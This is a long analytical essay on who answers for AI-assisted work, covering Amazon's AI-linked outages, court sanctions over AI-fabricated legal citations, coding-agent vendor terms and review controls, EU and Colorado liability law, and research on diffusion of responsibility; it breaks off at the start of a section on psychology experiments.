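In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Corey Quinn (2026) argues that Amazon is putting more energy into defending its AI's reputation than its engineers'. He could not recall AWS ever having demanded a newspaper correction over a routine outage, yet Amazon published two such rebuttals in three weeks once AI was involved. Quinn has an interest too, as a consultant who helps companies cut their AWS bills and makes a living partly from mocking AWS. Neither his interest nor Amazon's shows that their accounts are false, but Amazon's is a reason to want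 the evidence, and the company has published neither the incident reports nor the logs.

The engineers spoke publicly only through anonymous remarks to reporters. Amazon had built the tool, granted the permissions and employed the engineer, and it also decided where the error lay. Dekker warned about this situation, and a moral crumple zone can form this way. Reason observed in 1997 that blaming the people nearest the failure "deflects blame from the organization as a whole". In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) added that when different people keep having the same kind of accident, some of the causes must lie in the workplace. The December and March incidents loosely fit that description, since people in two separate divisions relied on what an AI tool proposed and the company's systems let the consequences spread. Two incidents are too few to prove a pattern, though the deleted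 line in the briefing note had claimed one.

On its face, Brandwine's own rule is stricter towards the engineer than a just culture would be. Hembree quotes him as saying that an outage caused by a script his agent wrote and ran is "still my responsibility". This is reasonable if it means that engineers must watch their agents, report failures and help repair them. It would be unfair as a rule about blame, because it would hold the December engineer culpable even if an administrator had misconfigured the role. Amazon now gives each agent its own identity, so its logs can show whether a command came from a person or from an agent acting for them. An investigator would still need to find out who had granted the access and what pressure the engineer was under.

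Some of that pressure came from management. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of staff to use its AI tools every week and were tracking adoption closely. Amazon had not mentioned this goal in either of its statements about the outages. In October 2026, Terkowitz, a senior Amazon engineer, published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's developers about how it would judge their work. Terkowitz (2026) called measures such as AI adoption "deeply flawed" and warned that they could do harm as targets, although he also thought they correlated well with results and urged everyone to use AI daily.

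## Lacey v. State Farm: an AI-written outline passed between two law firms

In a 2025 insurance case in Los Angeles, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare a faulty outline for a legal brief and emailed it to colleagues at another firm. A retired judge made the people who had handled the outline explain in sworn statements what they had done, and then decided who should pay. Amazon, by contrast, investigated its own outages and published only its conclusions.

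Jackie Lacey sued State Farm, accusing it of denying or delaying an insurance claim in bad faith. She wanted to see notes by its claims staff, but State Farm said many were privileged, meaning legally protected from disclosure. In January 2025 the federal court for the Central District of California appointed Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, as special master, someone who handles part of a case on a judge's behalf. His sanctions order, C.D. Cal. (2025), has the lawyers' declarations attached, so we can compare what each of them assumed about the others.

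### How the outline became a brief

Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. On 7 April Wilner asked both sides for a short extra brief on whether he should read the disputed notes himself. Trent Copeland, the Ellis George partner leading on the issue, was preparing for a trial that would start on 14 April, the day the brief was due. He did some research with CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, both made for lawyers, and briefly with Google's Gemini. On 9 April he emailed his notes and an outline to Ryan Keech and Keian Vahedy, a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. He didn't mention AI, and they didn't ask where the citations came from.

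Vahedy drafted the brief. He found further cases in the Westlaw database and checked those, but he used the outline's cases without looking them up. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed that the outline's sources were "already cite checked". The draft went back and forth over a weekend, and on 13 April Copeland told K&L Gates that his firm would finalise and file it. He signed it the next day.

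Each lawyer assumed the citations were checked at a different stage. Vahedy thought they had been checked before the outline reached him, Copeland thought whoever drafted the brief would check them, and Keech thought Ellis George would do it before filing. There were only 27 citations, so any of the lawyers could have checked them all in a few hours. By the time the brief came back to Copeland, his unchecked notes were mixed with K&L Gates's research, and he took all of it for finished work.

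About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases, *Booth v. Allstate* and *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, did not exist. The brief also attributed several quotations to real cases that did not contain them. Wilner considered wrong page numbers a mild fault. He attributed the false research to AI, although Copeland wrote that he might have miscopied some of it himself.

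### The correction that left errors in place

The brief impressed Wilner, so he looked up several of its cases to read more. He could not find *Booth*, or a helpful quotation attributed to *National Steel Products*, a real case. Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 April he asked the lawyers to check both. About two hours later he received a new version without them and an email from Vahedy saying they had been "inadvertently included". The email did not mention AI, and the new brief still had about half a dozen of the AI's errors.

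One of the corrections was also poor. The first brief had cited *Booth* to show that California courts were especially sceptical of privilege claims like State Farm's. The revised brief kept that sentence but supported it with a decision from the Arizona Supreme Court rather than a California court.

The lawyers treated Wilner's message as a list of two citations to fix, but it was also evidence about the other 25. Suppose he had looked up five citations at random. If only two of the 27 had been bad, he would have had less than a 3% chance of finding both. If nine had been bad, he would have had about a 55% chance of finding at least two. His choice was not really random, but two bad citations in a small sample should still have worried the lawyers. Keech wrote that he had felt confident there were no others, and had thought the trouble probably came from problems with uploading the document.

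The next day Wilner demanded an explanation and told Copeland or Keech to check every citation personally. Both did, and so did Vahedy. Their three lists have the same ten entries in nearly the same words, and Copeland mentioned comparing his findings with his colleagues'. All three give page 477 for a sentence in *National Steel Products*, although Wilner had already told them he found it on page 483. The sentence may appear on both pages. If it doesn't, three lawyers made the same mistake under oath, and their agreement is little better evidence than one person's check.

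### Why the firms paid and the lawyers did not

In his order of 5 May, Wilner blamed the lawyers for not disclosing the use of AI, for not checking the first brief, and for submitting a second one that was still defective. He thought the last was perhaps the worst. He wrote that Copeland had "put those professionals in harm's way" by sending colleagues AI material without telling them, but he also thought the colleagues should have checked it and had missed a clear chance to correct the problem.

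Wilner struck out every version of the brief and refused Lacey the documents she had sought. He ordered the firms to pay State Farm $31,100, with about $26,100 for his own fees for handling the matter and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal bill of nearly $25,000. The firms were jointly and severally liable, so State Farm could demand the whole sum from either. Wilner did not specify in the order how they should split it.

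K&L Gates had argued that it deserved no sanction because its lawyers on the case had no access to AI tools, had not known that Copeland used any, and had neither signed nor filed the brief. Accounts differ on who filed the corrected version. According to the C.D. Cal. order, K&L Gates submitted it, but Keech swore that Copeland filed it and Vahedy sent only the email. Wilner evidently did not think the difference mattered much, since K&L Gates had drafted the brief and its associate had told him that the problem was fixed.

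A federal court in California generally can't impose sanctions on its own initiative for ordinary carelessness. Wilner had to find conduct "tantamount to bad faith", which can mean recklessness combined with something more, such as an improper purpose. He found the recklessness in the three failures "taken together", and the improper purpose in trying to influence his decision. The finding of improper purpose is weak, because every brief tries to influence the person deciding the case. Combining the failures was probably essential, at least for K&L Gates, whose lawyers had no part in the first one. Trusting a senior colleague's outline would hardly amount to bad faith by itself.

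Dennis Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, objected to holding an organisation responsible as a whole when one can judge each person's contribution. Wilner could have judged each lawyer's contribution from their declarations. Instead, he called the affair a "collective debacle" and penalised no individual. He said the lawyers' admissions had been "full, fair, and sincere" and saw no justice in "piling on". Copeland had volunteered that he already knew he was supposed to double-check AI's sources, which made his position worse. Some airlines similarly reward candour by protecting pilots who report their mistakes, but these lawyers admitted using AI only after Wilner had ordered them to explain.

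Lacey had done nothing wrong and did not have to pay, but she lost her chance to see the documents. Wilner acknowledged this and thought that losing a motion would deter other lawyers. He was neutral between her and State Farm, but the brief had misled him. He had almost put the false cases into an order of his own, a prospect he called "scarier" than reading them.

### What a signature settles

The lawyers' basic duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs, files, submits or later argues for a court paper certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that signers cannot delegate this duty, so a partner who asks an assistant to look up cases is still responsible if they don't exist.

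State courts can be just as strict. In December 2025 a California appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the judges held the lawyer who signed the brief responsible for its content whether or not he had used AI.

A signature gives the court at least one person who cannot claim that checking was somebody else's job. In Lacey's case that was Copeland. If the duty to check had ended with him, K&L Gates could have built a brief around invented cases, told Wilner it had repaired them, and borne no responsibility. But Rule 11 lets a court sanction any lawyer, firm or party for a violation, as Arnold & Porter's *Avoiding the Third Rail* (2012) explains. In an October 2025 case cited in D. Kan.'s *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), an Oklahoma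 federal court imposed a $1,000 fine on a lawyer who had signed a document without reviewing it and a $2,000 fine on another who was on the case but had not signed.

### How later courts divided the blame

In December 2025, the court that had handled Lacey's case dealt with another case of AI-generated work passed between lawyers, in a lawsuit against the owner of OnlyFans. Celeste Boyd, who was working with the firm Hagens Berman, had used ChatGPT on parts of the briefs without checking the results. ABA Journal's *Plaintiffs firm fined for filing 'hallucinated' material in OnlyFans case* quotes Robert Carey, a partner at the firm, as saying that she had not followed the firm's AI protocols. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025) reports fines totaling $13,000 on the firm, Carey and Boyd over four briefs. Hagens Berman normally proofread contributions from other firms, but had not proofread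 Boyd's because of their long and close relationship, which was much the same reason Keech had given for trusting Copeland.

That account of the skipped step comes from Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, a Philadelphia federal judge's ruling on a similar failure within one firm. Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer, had a new law clerk help prepare a motion and double-check the citations. The clerk assured her that she had checked them, but at least eight were false. Anderson's staff had just caught the clerk secretly using AI in two other cases when the other side pointed out an invented quotation in this one, but nobody rechecked the motion. Anderson later fired the clerk. Kearney called the firing "a misallocation of responsibility" and fined Anderson personally, rather than her firm.

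In the Kansas case, five lawyers signed two briefs after one of them, Sandeep Seth, had asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour. The court found that all five had broken Rule 11 and set penalties by relative fault. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* lists the amounts.

| Case | Person who used AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Lacey (May 2025) | No personal penalty | Two firms, $31,100 between them |
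| OnlyFans (December 2025) | $3,000 | Signing firm and its partner, $10,000 |
| Lifetime Well (January 2026) | No court penalty, but lost her job | Supervisor, $4,000; local lawyer, no fine |
| Lexos (February 2026) | $5,000 and removal from the case | Two senior lawyers who signed unread, $3,000 each; local lawyer, $1,000; associate, nothing |

None of these courts excused lawyers for not knowing that a colleague had used AI. The District of Kansas court also rejected the argument that a firm's ban on AI was enough protection, since a ban does not bind lawyers at another firm or ensure that anyone checks the work they send.

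The courts were more lenient with the junior lawyers. Michael Doell, the Kansas associate, had made small edits to Seth's draft but had been told not to review its substance. The judge found that he had broken the rule too, but that his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". Vahedy had a weaker excuse, because he was the main drafter and nobody had told him to leave the citations alone.

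Overwork and distress played a part in several of these cases. Copeland had a trial to prepare, Anderson complained that she had only three business days for her motion, and Seth's mother and aunt were dying. The Kansas judge sympathised but pointed out that Seth could have asked for more time or for his colleagues' help. A safety researcher would also want to know why none of his colleagues had noticed that he needed help.

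The courts disagreed about who deserved the largest penalty. The Kansas court gave it to the person who used AI, the only one who knew where the citations came from. In the OnlyFans case, the signing firm and its partner paid more than three times as much as Boyd, perhaps because the firm had a suitable check and skipped it. A personal fine gives a lawyer a reason to read before signing, while joint liability gives each firm a reason to check what the other sends, because it may have to pay the full amount.

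Some of the difference comes from the law. In Philadelphia negligence is enough for sanctions, and the Kansas court judges lawyers by what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so both courts could find fault with each signer separately. But a court in Wilner's own district imposed the OnlyFans fines, so he could probably have singled people out too.

Penalties have varied for local lawyers, whom courts require when the main lawyers come from elsewhere. Kearney did not fine one who had signed without reading the cases, but who had accepted responsibility and taken a course on AI. Although the Kansas local lawyer had read the briefs, which reached him on the day they were due, he paid $1,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge sanctioned two lawyers but spared their local colleague, who had received a brief at the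 last minute and took responsibility for it.

### What carries over to code

Software teams could copy one remedy without needing a judge, by stating at each handoff what nobody has checked yet. If Copeland had written that he had not looked up the cases, Vahedy would have known to look them up. A general note that he had used AI would have been less useful, and would not have covered mistakes in his own copying. Teams can also learn from the failed correction that when somebody finds two faults in a generated artifact, the rest of it needs checking too.

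K&L Gates restricted the use of AI tools, but AI-generated research still got into its brief. Similarly, a company that forbids its programmers to use coding agents can still import generated code from a supplier or a public repository.

Citations, however, are much easier to check than code. A lawyer can confirm before the deadline whether each cited case exists. The refund function worked with the first team's bank and failed only when another team used it with a different one. If signing off on code meant vouching for every later use of it, no programmer could honestly do so.

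A lawyer also knows before signing what the signature means. Depending on the project, an approval in a code repository may mean that the reviewer tested the change or only that she had no objection. Punishing her by the lawyers' standard would hold her to a promise she may not have made. The Linux kernel's policy is closer to the legal model because it makes the human submitter take full responsibility for generated code.

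Most software teams also have no one like Wilner, who gave the lawyers three days to produce sworn accounts and later obtained the outline. Nobody has published comparable records for Moonwell's faulty price feed. Even Wilner dealt with only part of the chain. He required nothing from the companies behind CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Gemini, which had not signed anything.

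## Who must check, according to coding tools, contracts and the law

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for its contents, but no equivalent rule covers a developer who approves a coding agent's change. She has to work out her duties from the tool's documentation, the provider's terms of service and her employer's policies, which different people wrote for different purposes.

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined whether the documentation for coding tools and the providers' terms are consistent. They archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct. Some describe four coding agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Others describe the controls GitHub applies to a change regardless of which tool made it. The remaining 18 are terms and policies from seven providers, including the makers of these agents.

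The researchers divided the life of a change into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automated checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. They looked at these events along five dimensions:

- **Authority:** who may act.
- **Execution:** who acted, and under whose name.
- **Verification:** who must check, and whether anything forces them to.
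- **Consequence:** whether the user or the provider answers for the output under the contract.
- **Record:** what evidence remains afterwards.

In the refund story, for example, the reviewer had the authority to approve the change, and the project's history recorded his approval but not what he had checked.

Farrag and Saber studied only documents, so their findings concern what vendors had published by August 2026, and teams may work quite differently. A second person independently classified the checking mechanisms and agreed with the first on 23 of 25 decisions. Both disagreements were about a GitHub rule that the second person could not find in the archive because the saved web address led to an error page. The researchers then retrieved the correct page.

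### The contract and the product

Under the providers' terms, users are responsible for the output. GitHub's terms for individuals, for example, make them responsible for reviewing, testing and validating it before use. But none of the 18 policy documents ties this duty to a step in the work, such as approving a change, merging it or releasing it. Farrag and Saber searched the documents for words naming the nine events. Words for five of the events never appeared, and words for the other four appeared only with unrelated meanings, such as the assignment of a licence.

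Cursor also sells a product that does some of the checking its terms assign to the user. Clause 1.4 makes users responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions and for all the risks of using them. Yet Cursor's documentation describes a feature in which an agent scores the risk of each pull request and can approve those below a level the customer has set. The agent withholds approval if an AI reviewer has found something that needs a person's attention, and Cursor warns that the feature does not replace a full code review. But nothing in the documentation requires a person to read a change that looks safe.

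Farrag and Saber accept that this isn't necessarily a contradiction. A customer who leaves the evaluation to Cursor's agent can still be responsible for it, just as a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for an assistant's research. But the customer may have thought about risk only once, when setting the level. A harmful change of a few lines can get a low risk score, as Moonwell's faulty price feed might have.

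Much of this argument depends on one page of Cursor's documentation. But on 1 September, about two weeks after the researchers collected their documents, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code reviewer approve changes too. That feature is off by default.

GitHub's documentation describes an agent that writes changes and opens pull requests, but the AI section of its terms for individuals covers only "input" and "output" and never mentions an agent. Individual users have an explicit duty to check, but the three GitHub documents that apply to large companies buying volume licences contain no such duty. GitHub's 951-word supplement on AI services contains none of the 21 terms about checking that Farrag and Saber searched for. A shorter supplement from Sourcegraph, another provider, contains five of them and makes the customer "solely responsible for reviewing and validating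 any Outputs before use".

This difference may be smaller than it looks, because GitHub's agreement refers customers to Microsoft terms that the researchers did not retrieve. A company can also have a duty of care under general law, even if its contract doesn't mention one.

### Does the tool insist on a check, and who does it?

Oversight rules often use a single scale, from a person who must approve each step to no human involvement. Cursor's approving agent does not fit on that scale, because the tool requires a check but software performs it. Farrag and Saber therefore asked two questions: whether a mechanism blocks the work until it is checked, and whether a person does the checking.

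| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Work stops until the check happens** | GitHub waits for a user's click before it runs automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests | Cursor's agent approves changes below a set risk level |
| **Work can go on without it** | Claude Code's documentation advises users to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot comments on every pull request |

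A person in the top left has to act, but may be able to do so without thinking. GitHub intends users to read Copilot's code before they click to accept it, but the click works the same way if they haven't. This is true of any approval button. Nobody has found a way for software to detect whether a person has understood what is on the screen.

GitHub tries to ensure that a second person reviews Copilot's work by barring whoever asked for a change from giving the approval it needs. This would have required the developer in the refund story to find a colleague, which she did anyway. But the rule applies only to projects that require approvals, and that setting appears to be off by default.

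Customers can choose not to enforce most compulsory checks. Of the 18 mechanisms that Farrag and Saber tabulated, 15 block work until the check happens. According to the vendors' documentation, customers can leave 13 of those 15 off, switch them off or let some users bypass them. Vendors did not clearly state the default setting for nine of the 15, and Farrag and Saber inferred that it was off. A manager who has read that a coding agent supports required approvals may therefore wrongly assume that the company has them. Amazon made peer review of access to live systems mandatory only after its December outage.

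### What an investigator could find later

Farrag and Saber found no record, at any of the nine events, that a user had carried out the check the terms require. The records show that someone submitted a review or merged a change, but not whether that person read the code or what they looked for.

The finding about missing records is a claim that something is absent, and the study's other claims of this kind were often wrong. The researchers first identified eight points on which they thought a vendor documented nothing. Other readers refuted five of these, mostly by finding pages that the first reader had missed. One such page described a mode in which Claude Code blocks merging changes that no human has approved. The finding about missing records has also had several careful readings, but Farrag and Saber say that readers should weigh it against that error rate.

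It is still plausible, because reading doesn't leave a record by itself. If a company made reviewers tick a box marked "I have read this", the ticks would be weak evidence that they had. An investigator would learn more from a short note of what the reviewer tried. The refund reviewer could have written "Tested against our bank only" in a few seconds, and that might have warned the team that later used another bank.

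A pull request's page on GitHub normally shows who approved it for as long as the repository exists, so the researchers go too far in concluding that after seven months nobody could establish from the published record who had endorsed a change. They base this on GitHub's audit log, which lists actions in an organisation's account. The log keeps a record of a submitted review for 180 days and does not distinguish an approval from a comment. These limits matter more when someone has deleted the pull request's page or disputes what it shows.

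Coding tools record how a change was made, but not in a common form. Copilot lists itself as the author of its commits and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the session log. Claude Code adds a line naming the model unless users switch this off. Cursor signs its agents' commits to confirm they came from Cursor, but does not document whether a person or the agent counts as the author. An investigator searching a large company's code for everything agents wrote would need to know all these conventions, and would still miss changes that people pasted in by hand.

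More formal systems such as in-toto and Sigstore can prove that a particular step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. They were built to stop attackers from putting altered software into a release.

Some evidence from actual projects supports the finding about records. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who manually inspected 717 pull requests from coding agents. Of those that people merged, 15.4% showed explicit reviewer involvement and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. About a third of the rejected ones had no visible reason for rejection. A reviewer could read every line and merge without comment, so these figures do not show how many changes went unread.

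### What users agree to

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. All the providers gave users both rights in the output and responsibility for it. OpenAI, for example, gives users ownership of its models' output and requires them to evaluate it for accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

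The providers differ more in who pays if something goes wrong. Anthropic's consumer terms limit the company's total liability to what the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. Under that clause, a developer who had paid $120 could recover at most $120, even if faulty code had cost her $18,000 in duplicate refunds. Replit, JetBrains and Cursor go further and require users to indemnify them, which means covering their losses from certain claims. OpenAI instead indemnifies its business customers against some claims about output, unless the customer ignored or disabled the relevant safety features.

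Treude thinks this arrangement made sense when a model completed a line of code and a person decided whether to keep it. The terms treat a long task that an agent plans and carries out as if the user had done each step. He suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying it out and merging the result. He also wants tools to record the prompts, the model version and the agent's actions, so that users can realistically do the checking they agreed to. In the refund story, such a log would have shown that the agent never looked up how the bank handled repeated requests.

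Contracts like these do little to assign the work of checking. The "user" who accepts business terms is usually a company, and the terms do not specify which employee must read the code. Most developers see the terms only when they open an account, if at all. People further down the line, such as the team that reused the refund function or the shop's customers, may never have agreed to them. The terms settle who pays between the provider and its customer, and the customer must organise the rest.

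### More approvals than anyone can read

A company can name a reviewer for every change and still give that person more than they can read. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that this is bound to happen once agents produce enough work. In their view, being responsible for a decision requires both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it in the time available. A responsibility vacuum, as they define it, occurs when a decision goes ahead although nobody has both.

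They express the limit as

G > τH

where G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, H is the number a person can properly check, and τ is a threshold that depends on the work and the reviewer. Above the threshold, they argue, reviewers stop trying to understand each change and rely on signals such as passing tests. The approval remains as a ritual.

*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies and reports that the median developer spent three hours a week on code review. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, a reviewer with that much time can check 12 changes a week (H). If agents raise the number of changes to 60 (G), the reviewer has three minutes for each. Of the developers surveyed, 47% expected to spend more time on review in five years and 23% expected to spend less, so most did not expect AI to relieve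 them of it. Some thought people would have to keep reviewing AI-generated code to help their companies avoid lawsuits.

Romanchuk and Bondar present no data, and their examples are schematic. Part of their argument needs no data because it follows from their definition that a person without enough time lacks capacity. But they also claim that review breaks down at a threshold rather than gradually, and that adding automated tests makes reviewers read less of the code. Both claims could be false. A test that reliably catches formatting errors might leave a reviewer more time for the difficult parts.

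They also assume that reviewers divide their time among all the changes. Someone with 60 changes could read the 12 riskiest properly and approve the others on trust. The reviewer would still take real responsibility for those 12, if they could identify them. Cursor's risk score is meant to automate that choice.

Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for a company whose agents outpace its reviewers. First, it can slow the agents to the reviewers' pace, which gives up much of their benefit. Second, it can make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system, with the power to decide how to test it. Camargo suggests a similar role for quality engineers, who would set the evidence needed for a release and question how the code was produced. Third, the company can let software make the decisions and accept liability as an organisation for whatever happens. Product liability law already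 works much like the third option, since an injured person can claim from the company without showing which employee made a mistake.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a law from 1985. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the new rules into national law. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

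Not every country will be ready for the new rules. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that in Germany they will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria consulted on its draft law until 12 November, but that on 4 December the government had still not put a bill before parliament. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so Austrian claimants may have to rely on the older law for a while.

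The European Parliament and Council's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and treats software developers and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. For someone injured by a fault in AI-generated code, the main benefit is not having to find out who or what wrote the faulty line.

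Companies other than the manufacturer can also be liable, including the maker of a defective component and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can claim against the importer. The European Parliament also notes that online platforms can be liable for defective products sold through them, depending on how the platform presents the sale.

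Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, as the two law firms were in Lacey's case. If a smart thermostat with a supplier's faulty software lets a house freeze and the burst pipes cause €40,000 of damage, the owner can claim the full amount from the thermostat's manufacturer. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of it from the supplier. A small software firm can have the manufacturer agree in advance not to seek this money, but that agreement does not reduce what the homeowner receives. A company also cannot use a contract term, such as a $100 cap, to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive.

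Technical evidence is hard for outsiders to obtain, so the new law also makes proof easier for claimants. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists duties to disclose evidence and presumptions of defect among the main changes. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. It must presume the product defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and a provenance record showing how it tested the code would help.

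The directive is also better suited to latent conditions than a rule limited to the day of sale. Under the directive, a product remains under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. Januschewsky notes that a faulty or missing security update can therefore lead to liability long after the sale, as can any other faulty update. The directive would cover a change like Microsoft's July update if it had caused a type of damage that the directive recognizes.

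### Which incidents could the directive reach?

The directive covers none of the five main incidents in this account, because they all happened before it applies. It probably wouldn't cover most of them even if they happened again next year, because it excludes the kinds of loss they caused.

The directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover companies' losses, purely financial losses, property used only for work, or data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money an agent loses.

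That excludes most of what went wrong at Moonwell and Amazon. Moonwell's borrowers lost tokens, but the tokens were transferred at a bad price, not damaged or destroyed. A borrower might argue that a token is property and that losing it is enough, though this would stretch the wording. Amazon's shoppers lost the use of a website for some hours. Lacey lost her chance to see documents because of a faulty brief, and a brief is information, so it is not a product.

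The invented package react-codeshift comes closer to causing a covered loss. If an attacker had registered the name first and used it to publish a program that wiped people's disks, a hobbyist who lost family photographs and had no backup could have suffered such a loss. A professional developer could not claim for lost work files. Password theft would not count as destruction of data.

Even the hobbyist would struggle to find someone to claim against. The person who published the skill gave it away, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. It also treats the "mere source code of software" as information rather than a product, and a court might treat a text file of instructions the same way. The best claim would probably be against the company that sold the coding agent, if a court agreed that an agent is defective when it installs an unknown package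 without checking it.

The same exclusion makes it unclear whether the maker of a coding agent is liable for code the agent writes for someone else's product. The agent itself is a product, but the code it supplies is source code, which becomes part of a product only when another company builds and sells it. That company is then the manufacturer and is liable for the whole product. Similarly, if a company includes a defective free software component in its product, the directive lets injured people claim from the company but not from the volunteers who wrote the component. A router maker could be liable for a fault in the Linux kernel, while a developer who contributed the code outside any business would not be.

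This rule gives the company that sells the finished product a strong reason to check what it takes from others, but it does little for the people who lose money when nobody checks. They still have to rely on contract law or prove negligence, and then establish who should have done what.

### Competent overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some of the checking. Article 14 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to the conditions that Romanchuk and Bondar think reviewers lose at scale. A deployer could hardly comply with Article 26(2) by giving an untrained employee 60 decisions a day and no power to refuse any.

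Coding tools mostly fall outside these duties. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and Farrag and Saber found nothing in the classification that covers coding agents as such. An employer that screens applicants with an AI system would have to appoint competent overseers for it, but an online shop that lets an agent write its refund code would not. If a company used a coding agent to build a high-risk system, the duty would apply to the use of the finished system, not specifically to the review of its code.

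The duties for many high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in May the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay them, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). By November, Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) was describing revised compliance dates.

### Colorado divides the fault

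A Colorado law sets a rule for dividing fault between the company that makes an automated system and the one that uses it. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law replaces an earlier act that would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk AI and manage its risks.

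Colorado's new law covers technology that uses personal data to help make important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. If someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer by how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes that deployers remain liable for their own conduct, including uses the developer did not intend.

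Colorado's law does not create new cases in which one company must pay another's share of damages. Suppose a court awards a rejected tenant $100,000 and finds the developer 30% at fault and the landlord 70%. If each owes only its own share and the landlord is bankrupt, the tenant gets $30,000. Under joint liability, as in the EU directive, the tenant could collect the full $100,000 from the developer. The EU's rule better protects the person harmed but is less fair to a developer who did little wrong.

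Colorado also voids contract terms that make a business partner cover a company's liability for its own discriminatory acts in these decisions. An indemnity clause like those Treude found could therefore be void in a discrimination case, although it might still be valid for an ordinary software fault.

The fault rule applies only to discrimination claims, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The rule would therefore not cover a duplicated refund or a mispriced token. But the law is not limited to AI, so it could cover an ordinary program that a coding agent wrote, if a lender used the program to score applicants. The agent's maker would probably not count as a developer of the scoring program, because the law exempts those whose components end up in such a system without their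 knowledge.

The Colorado General Assembly's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, also defines a proper check in unusual detail. A person conducting "meaningful human review" must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it. They must consider the relevant primary evidence, know the system's purpose and limitations, and not simply default to its output. Clicking GitHub's button or glancing at passing tests would not meet that standard. People can ask for such a review after an unfavourable decision, but a company has to provide it only as far as is commercially reasonable.

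To make such reviews possible, developers must tell deployers what the system is intended for, what its known limitations are and when not to use it. They must also report important updates and keep records for at least three years. The law therefore requires the kind of information that went missing between the two refund teams. Developers have a further reason to document a system's purpose, because they can avoid liability when someone uses it for something else. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* describes that exception as covering uses the developer had not "intended, advertised, or contracted".

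Under a similar rule, the first team would have a good defence if it had documented that the refund function was only for banks that recognise repeated requests. It did not, so a court would have to work out the team's intention from a two-sentence request that did not mention the bank.

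## What experiments show about shared checking and blame

A contract or law can give someone the duty to check, but it cannot ensure that they check carefully. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how people's effort changes when others share a task. They have also studied how people assign blame after something goes wrong, and many recent experiments include an AI in the scenario.

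### Why people do less when others could act

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices, a recording, then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané explained this as diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less obliged to act when others could.

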